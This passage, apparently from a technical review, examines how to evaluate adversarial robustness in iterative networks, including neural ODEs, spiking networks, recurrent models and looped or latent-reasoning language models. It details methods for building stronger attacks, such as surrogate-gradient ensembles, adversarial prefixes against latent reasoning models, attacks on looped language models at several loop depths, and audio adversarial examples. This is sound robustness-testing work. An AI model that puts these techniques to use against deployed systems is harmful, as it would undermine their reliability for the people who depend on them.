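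The comparison has a gap because each network was trained with its own solver, so the networks also had different weights. A stricter test would take one trained network and change only how the attacker computes the gradient. This would be easy at a tolerance of 0.1, where the solver crossed the time interval in two steps. An attacker could record the lengths of those steps, hold them fixed, backpropagate through them, and then check each attacked image on the real adaptive solver. At a tolerance of 0.001, a 1,000-step attack increased the number of solver steps from three to four, so the attacker would have to record the lengths again as the image changed.

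The explanation that a loose tolerance disturbs the gradient is only partly convincing. Tightening the tolerance a hundredfold lowered SOBlock's accuracy under PGD from 71.2% to 63.9%, but doing so with another adaptive solver made almost no difference. Carlini and Wagner's attack also follows a gradient through the solver, yet it succeeded completely.

One possible explanation is that the solver computes small cross-entropy gradients inaccurately. Software for neural differential equations often computes gradients by solving a second equation backwards in time, with its own error tolerance. A confident network has a tiny cross-entropy gradient, and if that gradient is smaller than the tolerance, the solver can accept errors as large as the gradient itself. Carlini and Wagner's loss gives a much larger gradient, which the solver would have to compute accurately. Huang, Yu and colleagues did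 not test this explanation, but multiplying the cross-entropy loss by a large constant would be a simple way to do so.

More recent work on these models has not always used attacks that could find such problems. *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* (2025) limits how fast errors can grow by making the smallest sufficient change to the weights. Its comparison on Fashion-MNIST uses the single-step attacks FGSM and FGM. Limiting error growth might also help against stronger attacks, but single-step results can't show whether it does.

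*Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) measures vulnerability by how fast nearby inputs separate. The largest exponent at an input is

$$\Lambda = \frac{1}{T}\ln\left\|\frac{\partial z(T)}{\partial x}\right\|$$

where the norm is the greatest factor by which the network stretches a small change. This is still a local measure. In the earlier tanh loop with ten iterations, the analogous exponent at an input of 0.1 is about −2.5, which indicates strong contraction, although changing the input by 0.15 flips the output. At zero the exponent is 1.1. The measure would reveal the weakness only to someone who looked for high values throughout the permitted region, which is a search much like an attack.

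### Equilibrium propagation

Some models settle to a resting state without hiding the gradient. *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained with Equilibrium Propagation?* (Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues, 2024) tested convolutional networks with feedback between neighbouring layers. An energy function $\Phi$ defines the update, $s_{t+1} = \partial\Phi/\partial s_t$, while the image stays fixed. In training, the network first settles freely. It then settles again with small nudges towards and away from the right label, and the difference between these resting states determines the weight changes.

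Training does not need backpropagation through the iterations, but an attacker can still use it because every update is differentiable. The first layer also receives the image at each iteration, so the gradient still has a direct term after the state has settled.

Mansingh and colleagues checked for gradient masking by varying the number of iterations in a PGD attack from 10 to 70. They argued that if settling had destroyed the gradient, a longer run would have made the model look more robust. Instead, accuracy under attack fell, and the results at 60 and 70 iterations were nearly identical. This evidence is useful but weaker than it looks, because the short attacks may have done less damage only because they targeted a worse prediction. The prediction stays at chance for the first three iterations, before the signal reaches the last layer, and improves until the network settles.

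The table gives accuracy in per cent at an L-infinity limit of 8/255. The adversarially trained network learned from examples with an L2 limit of 1.0.

| Model | CIFAR-10, Square | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, Square | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 13 | 5 | 12 | 7 |
| Equilibrium propagation | 47 | 15 | 24 | 6 |
| Adversarially trained | 55 | 36 | 38 | 26 |

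AutoAttack was much stronger than Square on the equilibrium network, which is evidence against severe gradient masking. But AutoAttack removed most of the network's apparent robustness. On CIFAR-100, the equilibrium network's accuracy under AutoAttack was one point below the ordinary network's.

The CIFAR-10 figure of 15% is doubtful. The network's four AutoAttack results on that dataset, at L-infinity limits from 1/255 to 8/255, are identical to its four PGD results at L2 limits from 0.07 to 1.0. This is probably a copying error, so someone needs to rerun AutoAttack before anyone relies on the figure. Several of the adversarially trained baselines' scores under weak attacks are also higher than their clean accuracy, which suggests that the clean and attacked results came from different images or settings.

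The paper's summary averages accuracy over all attacks and strengths, which gives the equilibrium network 58%, close to the adversarially trained network's 61%. But an attacker would choose the more effective method. Under the stronger of the two attacks in the table, accuracy on CIFAR-10 is at best 15% for the equilibrium network and 36% for the adversarially trained one.

### Looped and fixed-point reasoning models

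Since 2025, researchers have built small looped networks that solve puzzles such as Sudoku, and several of these depend on the idea of a fixed point. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, one of the first, is trained with a one-step approximation of the implicit gradient, which its designers justified by appeal to a fixed point. *Less is More* (2025) objects that the model is unlikely to have reached one when the approximation is applied. That paper's own Tiny Recursive Model instead backpropagates through one full recursion, as *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes. An attacker who reused the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's training code would get the same kind of faulty gradient as in the unconverged image classifier.

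A model can have several fixed points for one puzzle. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) found that some fixed points of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model correspond to false solutions, and that the model tends to stay at the first fixed point it reaches. The gradient at the correct fixed point shows how that point would shift, but not how to make the model settle at a false solution. The early iterations determine where the state settles, so they may be a better target. The state may not settle at all. Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, describe looped models whose states oscillate, cycle or drift.

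The model in *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) stops iterating when its solver converges, so a changed input can change the number of iterations here too. The paper tests the model only on algorithmic tasks. No one seems to have published an adversarial attack on any of these puzzle solvers. Part of the difficulty is choosing a threat model, because changing one clue in a Sudoku can change the right answer. An attacker could instead relabel the digits or swap rows within a band, which changes the solution in a known way and leaves the puzzle just as hard.

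There is better evidence about convergence for looped language models. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) examined eight of them. In those that reread the prompt at every iteration, including Huginn, the state settled for 98% to 100% of tokens. In the smaller base version of Ouro, which receives the prompt only in its initial state, it settled for 10% to 19%. The paper counts a state as settled if its last changes were less than a quarter as large as its first ones, which doesn't guarantee that an implicit gradient would be accurate.

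Running such a model for longer does not always help. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* found that too many iterations can make predictions worse, and Olszowiec and colleagues saw Ouro's accuracy fall when they ran it past the four iterations used in training. An attacker therefore needs the gradient of the computation over the number of iterations used in deployment, whether or not the model has converged by then.

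Olszowiec and colleagues also added random noise to the state at the start of the loop. Models that read the prompt once produced broken or unrelated text when the noise was four times the size of the state, while noise fifty times the size of the state hardly affected models that read the prompt repeatedly. This shows that rereading the prompt repairs a damaged state, but it doesn't show that rereading protects against a changed prompt.

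Researchers have begun to attack looped language models directly. *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* (2026) builds adversarial prompts against Ouro at each depth from one loop to four, then tests every set at all four depths. This corresponds to attacking each pass of a feedback network, and it can reveal that a model is safe at one depth and unsafe at another.

The fullest recent tests concern a related design, in which a language model feeds its own continuous states back as intermediate reasoning instead of writing words. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked such models by adding to arithmetic problems a five-token prefix chosen to produce a wrong answer. The attack used gradients only to shortlist replacement tokens and then tried the candidates on the real model, which limits the harm from a bad gradient. The accuracy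 of CODI, one such model, fell from 56.0% to 3.9%, while that of the model it was built from, which writes out its reasoning, fell from 40.7% to 25.3%. The difference may partly reflect a weaker attack on the second model, since gradients do not pass easily through words the model has written. However, the models with hidden reasoning were also more fragile when the attacker used a fixed set of distracting sentences and no gradients.

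Chen and colleagues attacked three image-and-text models with a method that closely resembles a first-pass attack. They changed each pixel by at most 4/255 to make a wrong answer more likely, as measured just before the hidden reasoning began. Accuracy on one test of visual detail fell from 70–73% to 0.3–6.3%. Replacing the hidden reasoning states with zeros had almost no effect on accuracy, so the loop had little influence on the answer and could have done little to protect it.

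*Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a robot-control model that repeatedly refines a hidden state. The model's success rate was 14.8% under random sensor noise and zero under ten-step PGD, and two models without this repeated refinement were far more robust. The three models also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the refinement.

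## Attacking spiking networks

Every hidden unit in a spiking network is a hard gate applied at every iteration, whereas CNN-F has hard gates only at some points. The exact gradient of a spiking network is therefore zero on almost every input. Every gradient attack depends on what the attacker substitutes for the true derivative, and a poor choice can make a fragile network look robust.

### The neuron and its threshold

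The spiking rule given earlier describes the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which keeps a fraction $\beta$ of its charge at each iteration and fires at the threshold $\vartheta$. In that rule, a spike lowers the charge by $\vartheta$ (a soft reset), but some networks reset it to zero (a hard reset). For still images, most of the evaluations below use direct coding, which feeds in the same pixel values at every iteration.

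A neuron with a weight of 1, $\beta = 0.5$, $\vartheta = 1$ and a constant input of 0.4 has charges of 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75 over four iterations, so it never fires. A slightly larger input raises the charge but still causes no spike, so the derivative of the spike count is zero. At an input of 0.54, the fourth charge reaches 1.01 and the neuron fires, but the derivative is zero there too.

A surrogate gradient replaces the missing derivative on the backward pass only, so it is a case of BPDA. A common choice is a triangle of width $\gamma$ centred on the threshold:

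$$h(u) = \frac{1}{\gamma^2}\max(0,\; \gamma - |u - \vartheta|), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u_t} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_t}\,h(u_t) + \beta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_{t+1}}$$

The second equation passes the gradient back through time. Its first term is the effect of a spike at iteration $t$, and its second is the effect of the charge that remains in the neuron afterwards. This version treats the reset as a constant. For the neuron above, three widths give very different results:

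| Iteration | Charge | Surrogate, width 0.2 | Surrogate, width 1 | Surrogate, width 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Gradient of the spike count | | 0 | 3.9 | 1.8 |

The attack never changes the input with a width of 0.2, but correctly increases it with a width of 1. A width of 3 also gives the right sign here, but it passes gradients through neurons that no permitted change could cause to fire. A neuron whose charge is 2 away from the threshold would get a surrogate of 0.11, so three such neurons with the opposite effect on the loss could outweigh the one that is about to fire. These errors compound in a deep network because the gradient passes through a surrogate in every layer.

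### The same network with seven backward passes

*Attacking the Spike* (Xu, Mahmood and colleagues, 2022) measured how much the choice of surrogate gradient matters. They left each network's forward pass unchanged and tried seven surrogates in the backward pass of Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. They used 1,000 correctly classified images from each CIFAR dataset and 2,000 from ImageNet. The table gives the percentage of images that the attack caused each network to misclassify at an L-infinity limit of 0.031. The last three networks were adversarially trained, using different methods.

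| Network | Data | Best surrogate | Worst surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, converted from an ordinary network | CIFAR-10 | 94.1 (arctan) | 21.8 (piecewise exponential) |
| VGG-16, trained directly | CIFAR-10 | 94.6 (arctan) | 17.4 (fast sigmoid) |
| VGG-16, trained directly | CIFAR-100 | 99.0 (arctan) | 19.7 (fast sigmoid) |
| SEW ResNet-18, a spiking residual network | CIFAR-10 | 93.0 (piecewise linear) | 64.3 (sigmoid) |
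| SEW ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 100 (arctan and piecewise exponential) | 94.8 (rectangle) |
| ResNet-18 with TRADES | CIFAR-10 | 56.0 (rectangle) | 34.1 (fast sigmoid) |
| VGG-11 with HIRE | CIFAR-100 | 95.9 (piecewise linear) | 26.2 (piecewise exponential) |
| ResNet-19 with TIC | CIFAR-10 | 100 (several) | 99.7 (fast sigmoid) |

On the directly trained VGG-16, 83% of these CIFAR-10 images appeared robust when the attack used the fast sigmoid surrogate, but only 5% did when it used the arctan surrogate.

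No surrogate was best in every test. The piecewise exponential was among the worst on the VGG networks and among the best on ImageNet. The surrogate used in training is not always a good choice for the attack either. HIRE, which trains on crafted input noise, has its own surrogate, and Xu and colleagues added it to the seven when they attacked HIRE's networks. It was the strongest choice on CIFAR-10, where it broke 98.5% of images, but it broke only 68.0% on CIFAR-100. The seven functions differ in width and height as well as shape, so the experiment does not show which property makes a surrogate good for attacks.

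### Ensembles of surrogates

Since the best surrogate is hard to predict, some testers now try many and count an image as robust only if the network still classifies it correctly under all of them. In *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025) used 19 backward passes, consisting of 16 surrogates of three shapes and three cruder approximations. Their defence converts an adversarially trained ordinary network into a spiking one, with 90% of its connections removed, and then trains it further. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.5% without an attack, and the table shows its accuracy under FGSM at 8/255.

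| Backward pass | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Triangle, width 0.25 | 84.0 |
| Triangle, width 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Triangle, width 1 (used in training) | 54.8 |
| Triangle, width 2 | 68.0 |
| Triangle, width 3 | 75.7 |
| Best single surrogate, an exponential | 50.4 |
| All 19 together | 41.1 |

The usual test, which uses only the training surrogate, overstated robustness by almost 14 points. Even the best single surrogate failed on some images where others succeeded. The gain from combining surrogates did not come merely from making more attempts. FGSM has no random start and the network's input coding is deterministic, so repeating the attack 19 times with one surrogate would produce the same image each time.

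FGSM is still a weak attack. With the same ensemble, ten-step PGD reduced accuracy to 26.1% and Auto-PGD to 21.1%. Square, which doesn't use gradients, reduced it only to 36.3% after 5,000 queries. That it did worse than the gradient-based attacks is some evidence against gradient masking. Schmolli and colleagues also varied the number of PGD steps on a network with 30% of its connections removed. Accuracy fell only from 28.9% at seven steps to 25.4% at forty.

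In their results, making the best exponential surrogate about three times as tall raised accuracy from 50.4% to 53.4%. This is unexpected because, in a plain stack of layers with the reset held constant, multiplying every surrogate by the same number rescales the whole gradient without changing its sign, so FGSM should produce the same image. Gradients through the reset probably explain the difference, because those paths cross extra surrogates and so grow faster with height. Attacks are worth running both with and without the reset's gradient.

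### Rate-based and adaptive gradients

Another approach uses each neuron's average firing rate instead of its exact spike times. The rate changes more smoothly with the input than a single spike does, and an attacker can use it to pass gradients between layers without following every spike back through time. RGA takes this approach, while HART combines rates with some timing information.

*Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) instead adapts the surrogate to the network under attack. Its method, PDSG, measures the standard deviation $\sigma$ of a layer's charges while the network runs and uses a bell curve of that width:

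$$h(u) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}\exp\left(-\frac{(u - \vartheta - 0.5\sigma)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The shift of $0.5\sigma$ compensates for most charges lying below the threshold. Without it, the attack would target mainly silent neurons rather than those that had fired. The table shows the percentage of successful PGD attacks at 8/255.

| Network | Training surrogate | RGA | HART | PDSG |
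|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 99.8 | 92.5 | 98.6 | 100 |
| ResNet-18 with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 28.2 | 46.5 | 59.6 | 62.2 |
| Spiking transformer, ImageNet | 99.9 | 2.8 | 100 | 100 |

PGD succeeds against the undefended ResNet-18 with almost any gradient, but the choice of gradient matters much more against the adversarially trained one. That network's clean accuracy was 90.7%. If the success rates count only images that it had classified correctly, its accuracy under attack was about 65% with the training surrogate and 34% with PDSG. The danger is the opposite with the transformer, because a tester who used only RGA would have found it almost perfectly robust.

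PDSG was not always the strongest attack either. On CIFAR-100 at 2/255, HART succeeded on 87.0% of images and PDSG on 78.5%. An adaptive surrogate is therefore a good addition to an ensemble but not a replacement for one. RGA can also be weaker than an ensemble. Against one of Schmolli and colleagues' networks on TinyImageNet at 4/255, ten-step PGD with RGA left 15.7% accuracy, while even single-step FGSM with the ensemble left 14.7%.

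A defender gains little by hiding the training surrogate, because the deployed network never uses it and an attacker can often find a better one. The PDSG paper, however, treats the surrogate as information that an attacker may lack.

Some spiking networks are trained without an end-to-end gradient, with each layer learning from a local signal. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) found that attacks using these networks' own backward pass suffer from gradient obfuscation. Its hybrid attack computes gradients on a substitute network, using surrogate derivatives for the spikes, and applies them to attack the locally trained network.

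The way an image is encoded can also hide the gradient. Poisson coding turns each pixel into random spikes by comparing its value with a new random number at every iteration, which adds a hard threshold and randomness. Against an undefended ResNet-18, PDSG under PGD succeeded on only 40% of images with Poisson coding, compared with 100% with direct coding. Before concluding that Poisson coding makes the network more robust, a tester should average the gradient over many random draws and use a surrogate for the comparison.

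Event cameras, which record changes in brightness, often supply frames containing only zeros and ones, so an attacker cannot add a small fraction to a pixel. The PDSG paper's attack for such inputs uses the gradient to shortlist pixels, flips each one separately to measure the real change in loss, and keeps the useful flips. It later removes any unnecessary flips. On the event-camera version of CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 82% of inputs while changing fewer than 800 values, or 0.24% of the total.

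### Do sparse gradients make a network robust?

Several recent defences deliberately make the input gradient sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MPD-SGR*, start from the fact that, over short distances, the change in loss is at most about $\sum_i |\delta_i\, \partial L/\partial x_i|$, where $\delta$ is the perturbation. They then train the network to keep its charges out of the range where the surrogate is non-zero. If the charges' distances from the threshold have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the penalty is the share that falls inside that range:

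$$\Omega = \Pr\bigl(|\mu + \sigma Z| < \gamma\bigr)$$

where $Z$ is a random number from the standard normal distribution. Without adversarial training, their VGG-11 kept 20.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under seven-step PGD, compared with 8.6% for the best earlier method they tested.

The argument has a gap because the bound depends on the network's true gradient, while the penalty controls a surrogate. Keeping charges away from the threshold can improve robustness, because a neuron with a wide margin is harder to flip. But it also removes the gradients that an attack using the same surrogate would follow.

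Scaling the example neuron separates these two effects. If its weight and threshold are both five times as large, it fires on exactly the same inputs as before and is no more robust. But its charges are now at least 1.25 from the threshold, so the surrogate of width 1 that gave a gradient of 3.9 now gives zero. Gradient sparsity therefore depends both on the surrogate's width relative to the scale of the charges and on how easily an input change can flip the neuron. PDSG avoids this particular problem because its width grows with the charges.

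In *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness*, Luu and Luu (2026) treat gradient sparsity as a natural source of robustness. Under seven-step PGD on CIFAR-10, their undefended SEW ResNet-50 had 40.6% accuracy, compared with 22.7% for a published defence. However, the undefended network's clean accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 92.7% for the defended one. In the smaller SEW ResNet-18, accuracy under PGD fell from 34.3% to 25.7% when they replaced max pooling, which passes a gradient only to the largest value in each region, with average pooling, which passes one to every value.

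This is expected whether sparse gradients cause robustness or merely obstruct the attack. Changing the pooling altered both the network and its gradient, so the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Luu and Luu cite the gradient's stable overall size as evidence against masking, but a gradient of normal size can still point in a useless direction. They concede that obfuscated gradients may have influenced their results and call for stronger attacks on such models. Xu and colleagues successfully attacked more than 90% of images on an undefended SEW ResNet-18, also on CIFAR-10. That network used direct coding and Luu and Luu's used a different scheme, so the comparison is only suggestive.

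In *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also push charges away from the threshold, and they add noise to the neurons. How robust their networks appear can depend heavily on the attack. Without adversarial training, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 51.4% under FGSM, 11.7% under seven-step PGD and 0.5% under forty-step PGD. When they combined their method with adversarial training, accuracy under forty-step PGD was 20.1%, compared with 12.9% for adversarial training alone. That gain could be real, but the main comparisons do not use an ensemble of surrogates, and when they averaged gradients over the neurons' noise, they used only three draws.

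Jiang and colleagues offer a transfer test as evidence against gradient obfuscation. Adversarial examples generated on a spiking network trained without their penalty were less effective against the defended network than white-box attacks. This makes severe obfuscation less likely, but the unpenalized network may be a poor substitute for the defended one. A white-box attack can also outperform a weak transfer attack and still miss many adversarial examples.

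A better test keeps the trained network fixed and changes only the backward pass. The tester varies the surrogate's width from a fraction of the charges' spread to several times that spread, and also tries other surrogate shapes, rate-based gradients and PDSG. Each attack runs until more steps stop helping. For Luu and Luu's networks, the tester could also keep max pooling in the forward pass and use average pooling's gradient in the backward pass. The tester should then run Square on the same images.

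If accuracy falls substantially as the gradient becomes denser, or if Square breaks many images that the original attack missed, the sparse gradient was keeping the original attack from finding adversarial examples. If accuracy hardly changes, it is more plausible that the network has a real margin, provided that the same attacks readily break an undefended copy.

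## Attacking networks that read sequences or act over time

Most image tests of spiking networks feed in the same picture at every iteration. A speech recogniser, a malware detector or a robot's controller gets new input at each step, so an attacker can choose when to change the input as well as how. Write $\delta_k$ for the change at step $k$, and keep $A_t$ and $B_k$ for the derivatives of the state with respect to the previous state and the input. To a first approximation, the changes shift the final state by

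$$\Delta h_T \approx \sum_{k=1}^{T} A_T A_{T-1} \cdots A_{k+1}\, B_k\, \delta_k$$

A change to an early input passes through the Jacobian of every later step, which may shrink or enlarge it. In the loop $h_t = a h_{t-1} + x_t$, run for twenty steps, changing only the first input by $\epsilon$ shifts the final state by $0.14\epsilon$ if $a = 0.9$ and by $6.1\epsilon$ if $a = 1.1$. Changing only the last input shifts it by $\epsilon$ in both cases. If the attacker changes every input by $\epsilon$, the shifts add up to $8.8\epsilon$ for $a = 0.9$ and $57\epsilon$ for $a = 1.1$, so a limit that looks strict for one step can allow a large change over a whole sequence.

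The threat model has to specify how many steps the attacker may change and whether the attacker knows the later inputs. An offline attacker, who tampers with a recording, has the whole sequence, while an online attacker, who tampers with a live signal, must commit to each change before the next input arrives. The offline attacker can do at least as well as the online one, so robustness to online attacks does not imply robustness to offline attacks.

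### Choosing changes from the Jacobian

In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues unrolled a recurrent network and computed how strongly each output step depends on each input step:

$$J[i,j] = \frac{\partial y^{(j)}}{\partial x^{(i)}}$$

To change output $j$ and little else, they altered the inputs with a large $J[i,j]$ and small derivatives for the other outputs. They tried this on a network trained on 100 pairs of synthetic sequences, each ten steps long, with five input values and three output values per step. Outputs in the data depended on inputs one or two steps earlier. In their example, altering one value at step 4 and one at step 6 changed the outputs at steps 5 and 8, which fits those lags. They give no success rate or average error. The experiment suggests that the Jacobian can be used to find which steps to alter,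 but it doesn't show how small a change would be enough.

Their second network, an LSTM, classified film reviews as positive or negative. Its dictionary held 10,000 words, and it represented each word by an embedding, a list of 128 numbers. The attack picks a position in the review and looks for the dictionary word $z$ that best matches

$$\mathrm{sign}(x_i - z) = \mathrm{sign}(J_i)$$

where $J_i$ is the derivative of the current class's score with respect to the embedding $x_i$. It repeats this at other positions until the classification flips. The attack succeeded on all 2,000 training reviews and changed 9.18 of 71.06 words on average. The network classified those reviews perfectly before the attack but got only 78.21% of test reviews right, so new reviews might need a different number of changes.

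With words, a gradient can only rank the candidates. It estimates the effect of swapping word $x_i$ for $z$ as

$$\Delta L \approx (z - x_i)^{\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}$$

This is accurate for small moves, but swapping one word for another is usually a large move. The sign rule is even cruder because it gives coordinates with tiny and large derivatives the same weight. The published algorithm also keeps using the Jacobian of the original review, although every swap changes all the later states. A stronger attack would recompute the gradient after each swap. Like Chen and colleagues' attack on latent reasoning models, it would use the gradient only to shortlist candidates, then test them on the real network.

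Word attacks also need a check that the altered text keeps its meaning. One of the altered reviews reads "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night", which is odd but still negative. If an attacker may replace nine words in seventy with anything in the dictionary, some reviews will actually become positive, and the network's new answer will be correct.

### Computing the perturbation as the input arrives

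Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin (2020), in *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks*, treat the network as a system to be steered and the perturbation as the control signal. They rewrite the recurrence in continuous time as $dh/dt = f(h, x)$ and choose a function $V(h)$ that grows as the state moves away from the region for the correct class. At each moment the attacker raises $V$ as fast as the limit $\alpha$ allows:

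$$\delta(t) = \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\left(\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_h V(h)\right)$$

This is FGSM applied one step at a time. It requires the weights, the current input and the current state, but no future inputs.

A second version pushes the state away from where it would otherwise have been. If $e$ is the gap between the attacked state and the clean one, then

$$\frac{de}{dt} = \bar A\, e + \bar B\, \delta$$

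where $\bar A$ and $\bar B$ are averaged derivatives of $f$ with respect to the state and the input. The attacker looks for a $\delta$ that satisfies $\delta = \alpha \bar B^{\top} e$, so that the second term can only widen the gap. Deka and colleagues prove that some perturbation makes the gap grow continually if $\mu(-\bar A) < 0$ at all times and for all gaps, where

$$\mu(M) = \lim_{\theta \to 0^+} \frac{\|I + \theta M\| - 1}{\theta}$$

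If the state is a single number, the condition means $\bar A > 0$, so two different states drift apart even without a perturbation. When the attacker computes the perturbation as the sequence runs, the proof also requires $\left(\partial f/\partial x\right)^{\top} e$ to be non-zero whenever $e$ is non-zero, so that the input can always act on the gap. The formula gives $\delta = 0$ when $e = 0$, so the attack needs a small disturbance from another source to start.

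The guarantee applies only to states, and two distant states can still produce the same label. Its condition also holds, at best, for a while along particular trajectories. The paper's worked example requires it at every state between −1 and 1 in a tanh network, which is impossible because the two states farthest apart in that range cannot move any farther apart. A network that fails the condition may still be fragile, like the tanh loop with resting points near 0.995 and −0.995.

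The attacks still worked well in several experiments. The accuracy of a recurrent network that read handwritten digits one row at a time fell from 96% to 61.3% at a perturbation size of 0.05 and to 29.8% at 0.1. On a network that recognised activities from motion sensors, the attack changed the answer for every recording of sitting or standing and 88.7% of walking recordings, but only 21.0% of recordings of lying down. Deka and colleagues report no whole-sequence attack on these recordings, so it is unclear whether lying down is hard to disguise or the step-by-step attack is weak on those recordings.

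They compared the two approaches on a toy task, classifying sine waves by their period. Both the attack that planned all 100 steps together and the step-by-step attack made the network give a wrong answer with over 94% confidence. However, they show this for only one input, on a network whose state has only two numbers.

A greedy attack can be much weaker than one that plans ahead. In the loop $h_t = -0.9h_{t-1} + x_t$, an attacker who wants a large final state and considers only the current step adds $\epsilon$ every time. After twenty steps these contributions have mostly cancelled, leaving a shift of $0.46\epsilon$. An attacker who alternates the signs gets $8.8\epsilon$, 19 times as much. Even an online attacker could do this, because the plan depends only on the weights and the length of the sequence. In a nonlinear network, the attacker could plan a few steps ahead using guessed inputs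 and revise the plan as real ones arrive.

Deka and colleagues also attacked a film-review classifier in a single pass through each review. The language model GPT-2 suggested 20 replacements that suited the preceding words, and the attack chose the nearest one in the right direction. The classifier's output for one review changed from 99.99% negative to 97.88% positive. They give examples but no success rate.

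### Speech, where small changes are possible

Sound is easier to attack than text in one respect, because the attacker can change every sample of a waveform slightly. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked DeepSpeech, a recogniser that divides audio into 50 frames per second, runs an LSTM over them and produces character probabilities for each frame. They adapted their L2 attack on image classifiers, adding a limit on the perturbation's loudness and lowering it after each success. They used the recogniser's training loss, which is the negative log of the total probability of all frame-by-frame spellings that reduce to the target phrase. They passed gradients back through the whole system, including the conversion of sound to frequencies, and optimised the whole recording at once, whereas earlier work on hidden voice commands had built them one frame at a time.

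With at most 5,000 attack steps, Carlini and Wagner produced all ten target phrases exactly for each of the 100 recordings. The mean distortion was −31 decibels, meaning the perturbation's peak was about 3% of the recording's. A single gradient step (FGSM) did not produce the chosen phrases, so a tester who tried only FGSM would have concluded that DeepSpeech resists targeted attacks. The step lowered the loss at first, but the loss soon levelled off, which Carlini and Wagner attribute to the frequency conversion and the many rounds of the LSTM.

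This attack succeeded, whereas in Gong and Poellabauer's work the gradient vanished over most of each recording. The difference is probably due to DeepSpeech producing an output for every frame, which puts each sample of sound close to a term of the loss. In a network that gives a single label at the end, the gradient has to pass back across the whole recording.

Carlini and Wagner then tried a loss that stops optimising a frame once the recogniser outputs the target character there. It reduced the mean distortion to −38 decibels, but the examples worked reliably only when the recogniser took the most likely character at each frame. A decoder that compared several spellings often produced a phrase close to the target but not identical. The final check therefore has to use the same decoder as the system being evaluated.

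### Agents with recurrent world models

When a recurrent network controls a robot, its actions affect what it observes next. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested four such agents, all from the Dreamer family, on 20 simulated tasks. Each agent has a world model, which is a recurrent network that updates a state from the camera image and the previous action and can also predict future states. An actor uses the state to choose the next action, and a critic estimates future reward.

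The attacker had full access to the agent and could change each pixel by up to $\epsilon$, using one or ten gradient steps. Zhang and colleagues tried five objectives: changing the action probabilities, making actions more random, lowering the critic's estimate, moving the state away from its clean value, and increasing the mismatch between the state and the world model's prediction. Lowering the critic's estimate did the most damage in 32 of the 80 agent-task pairs, and making actions more random did so in 28. A test with only one of these objectives would often have missed the most harmful attack.

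They studied timing on four of the tasks. The table gives scores for two agents, averaged over the five objectives, with the score under random noise for comparison. A score of 1 would mean the maximum return at every perturbation limit. The limits were 0, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. Because an attack can't change anything at a limit of 0, even one that reduced the return to zero at every other limit would leave about a sixth of the clean score.

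| Frames changed | R2-Dreamer, attacked | R2-Dreamer, noise | Dreamer-InfoNCE, attacked | Dreamer-InfoNCE, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| First half | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Second half | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Every 2nd | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Every 4th | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Every 6th | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Attacks in the first half of an episode generally did more damage than attacks in the second half, although both changed the same number of frames. Attacking every second frame, which also changed half of the frames, did more damage than the second-half attacks but less than the first-half attacks. Attacking every fourth frame did little more damage than noise.

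Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between the halves to errors that persist in the recurrent state. But errors can also persist in the simulated world, where a robot that has fallen stays down even if its network recovers at once. To separate the two effects, a tester could stop the attack halfway, leave the robot where it was, and recompute the recurrent state from the agent's past actions and clean versions of the frames it had received. If performance then recovered faster than it did without the recomputation, errors in the recurrent state had caused some of the lasting damage.

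### What frame-by-frame tests miss

Testing single frames from a fresh state misses any damage that builds up over time. ARB4WM avoids this by running whole episodes, but its attack maximises the loss for each frame separately, without accounting for the effect on later frames. The loop with the factor of −0.9 shows how much weaker such an attack can be than one that does.

For this reason, I would not read the full-episode results as the most an attacker could achieve, though Zhang and colleagues describe them roughly that way. Their ten-step attack is also quite weak. Each step is a tenth of the maximum allowed change to a pixel, so a pixel reaches that maximum only if all ten steps move it in the same direction.

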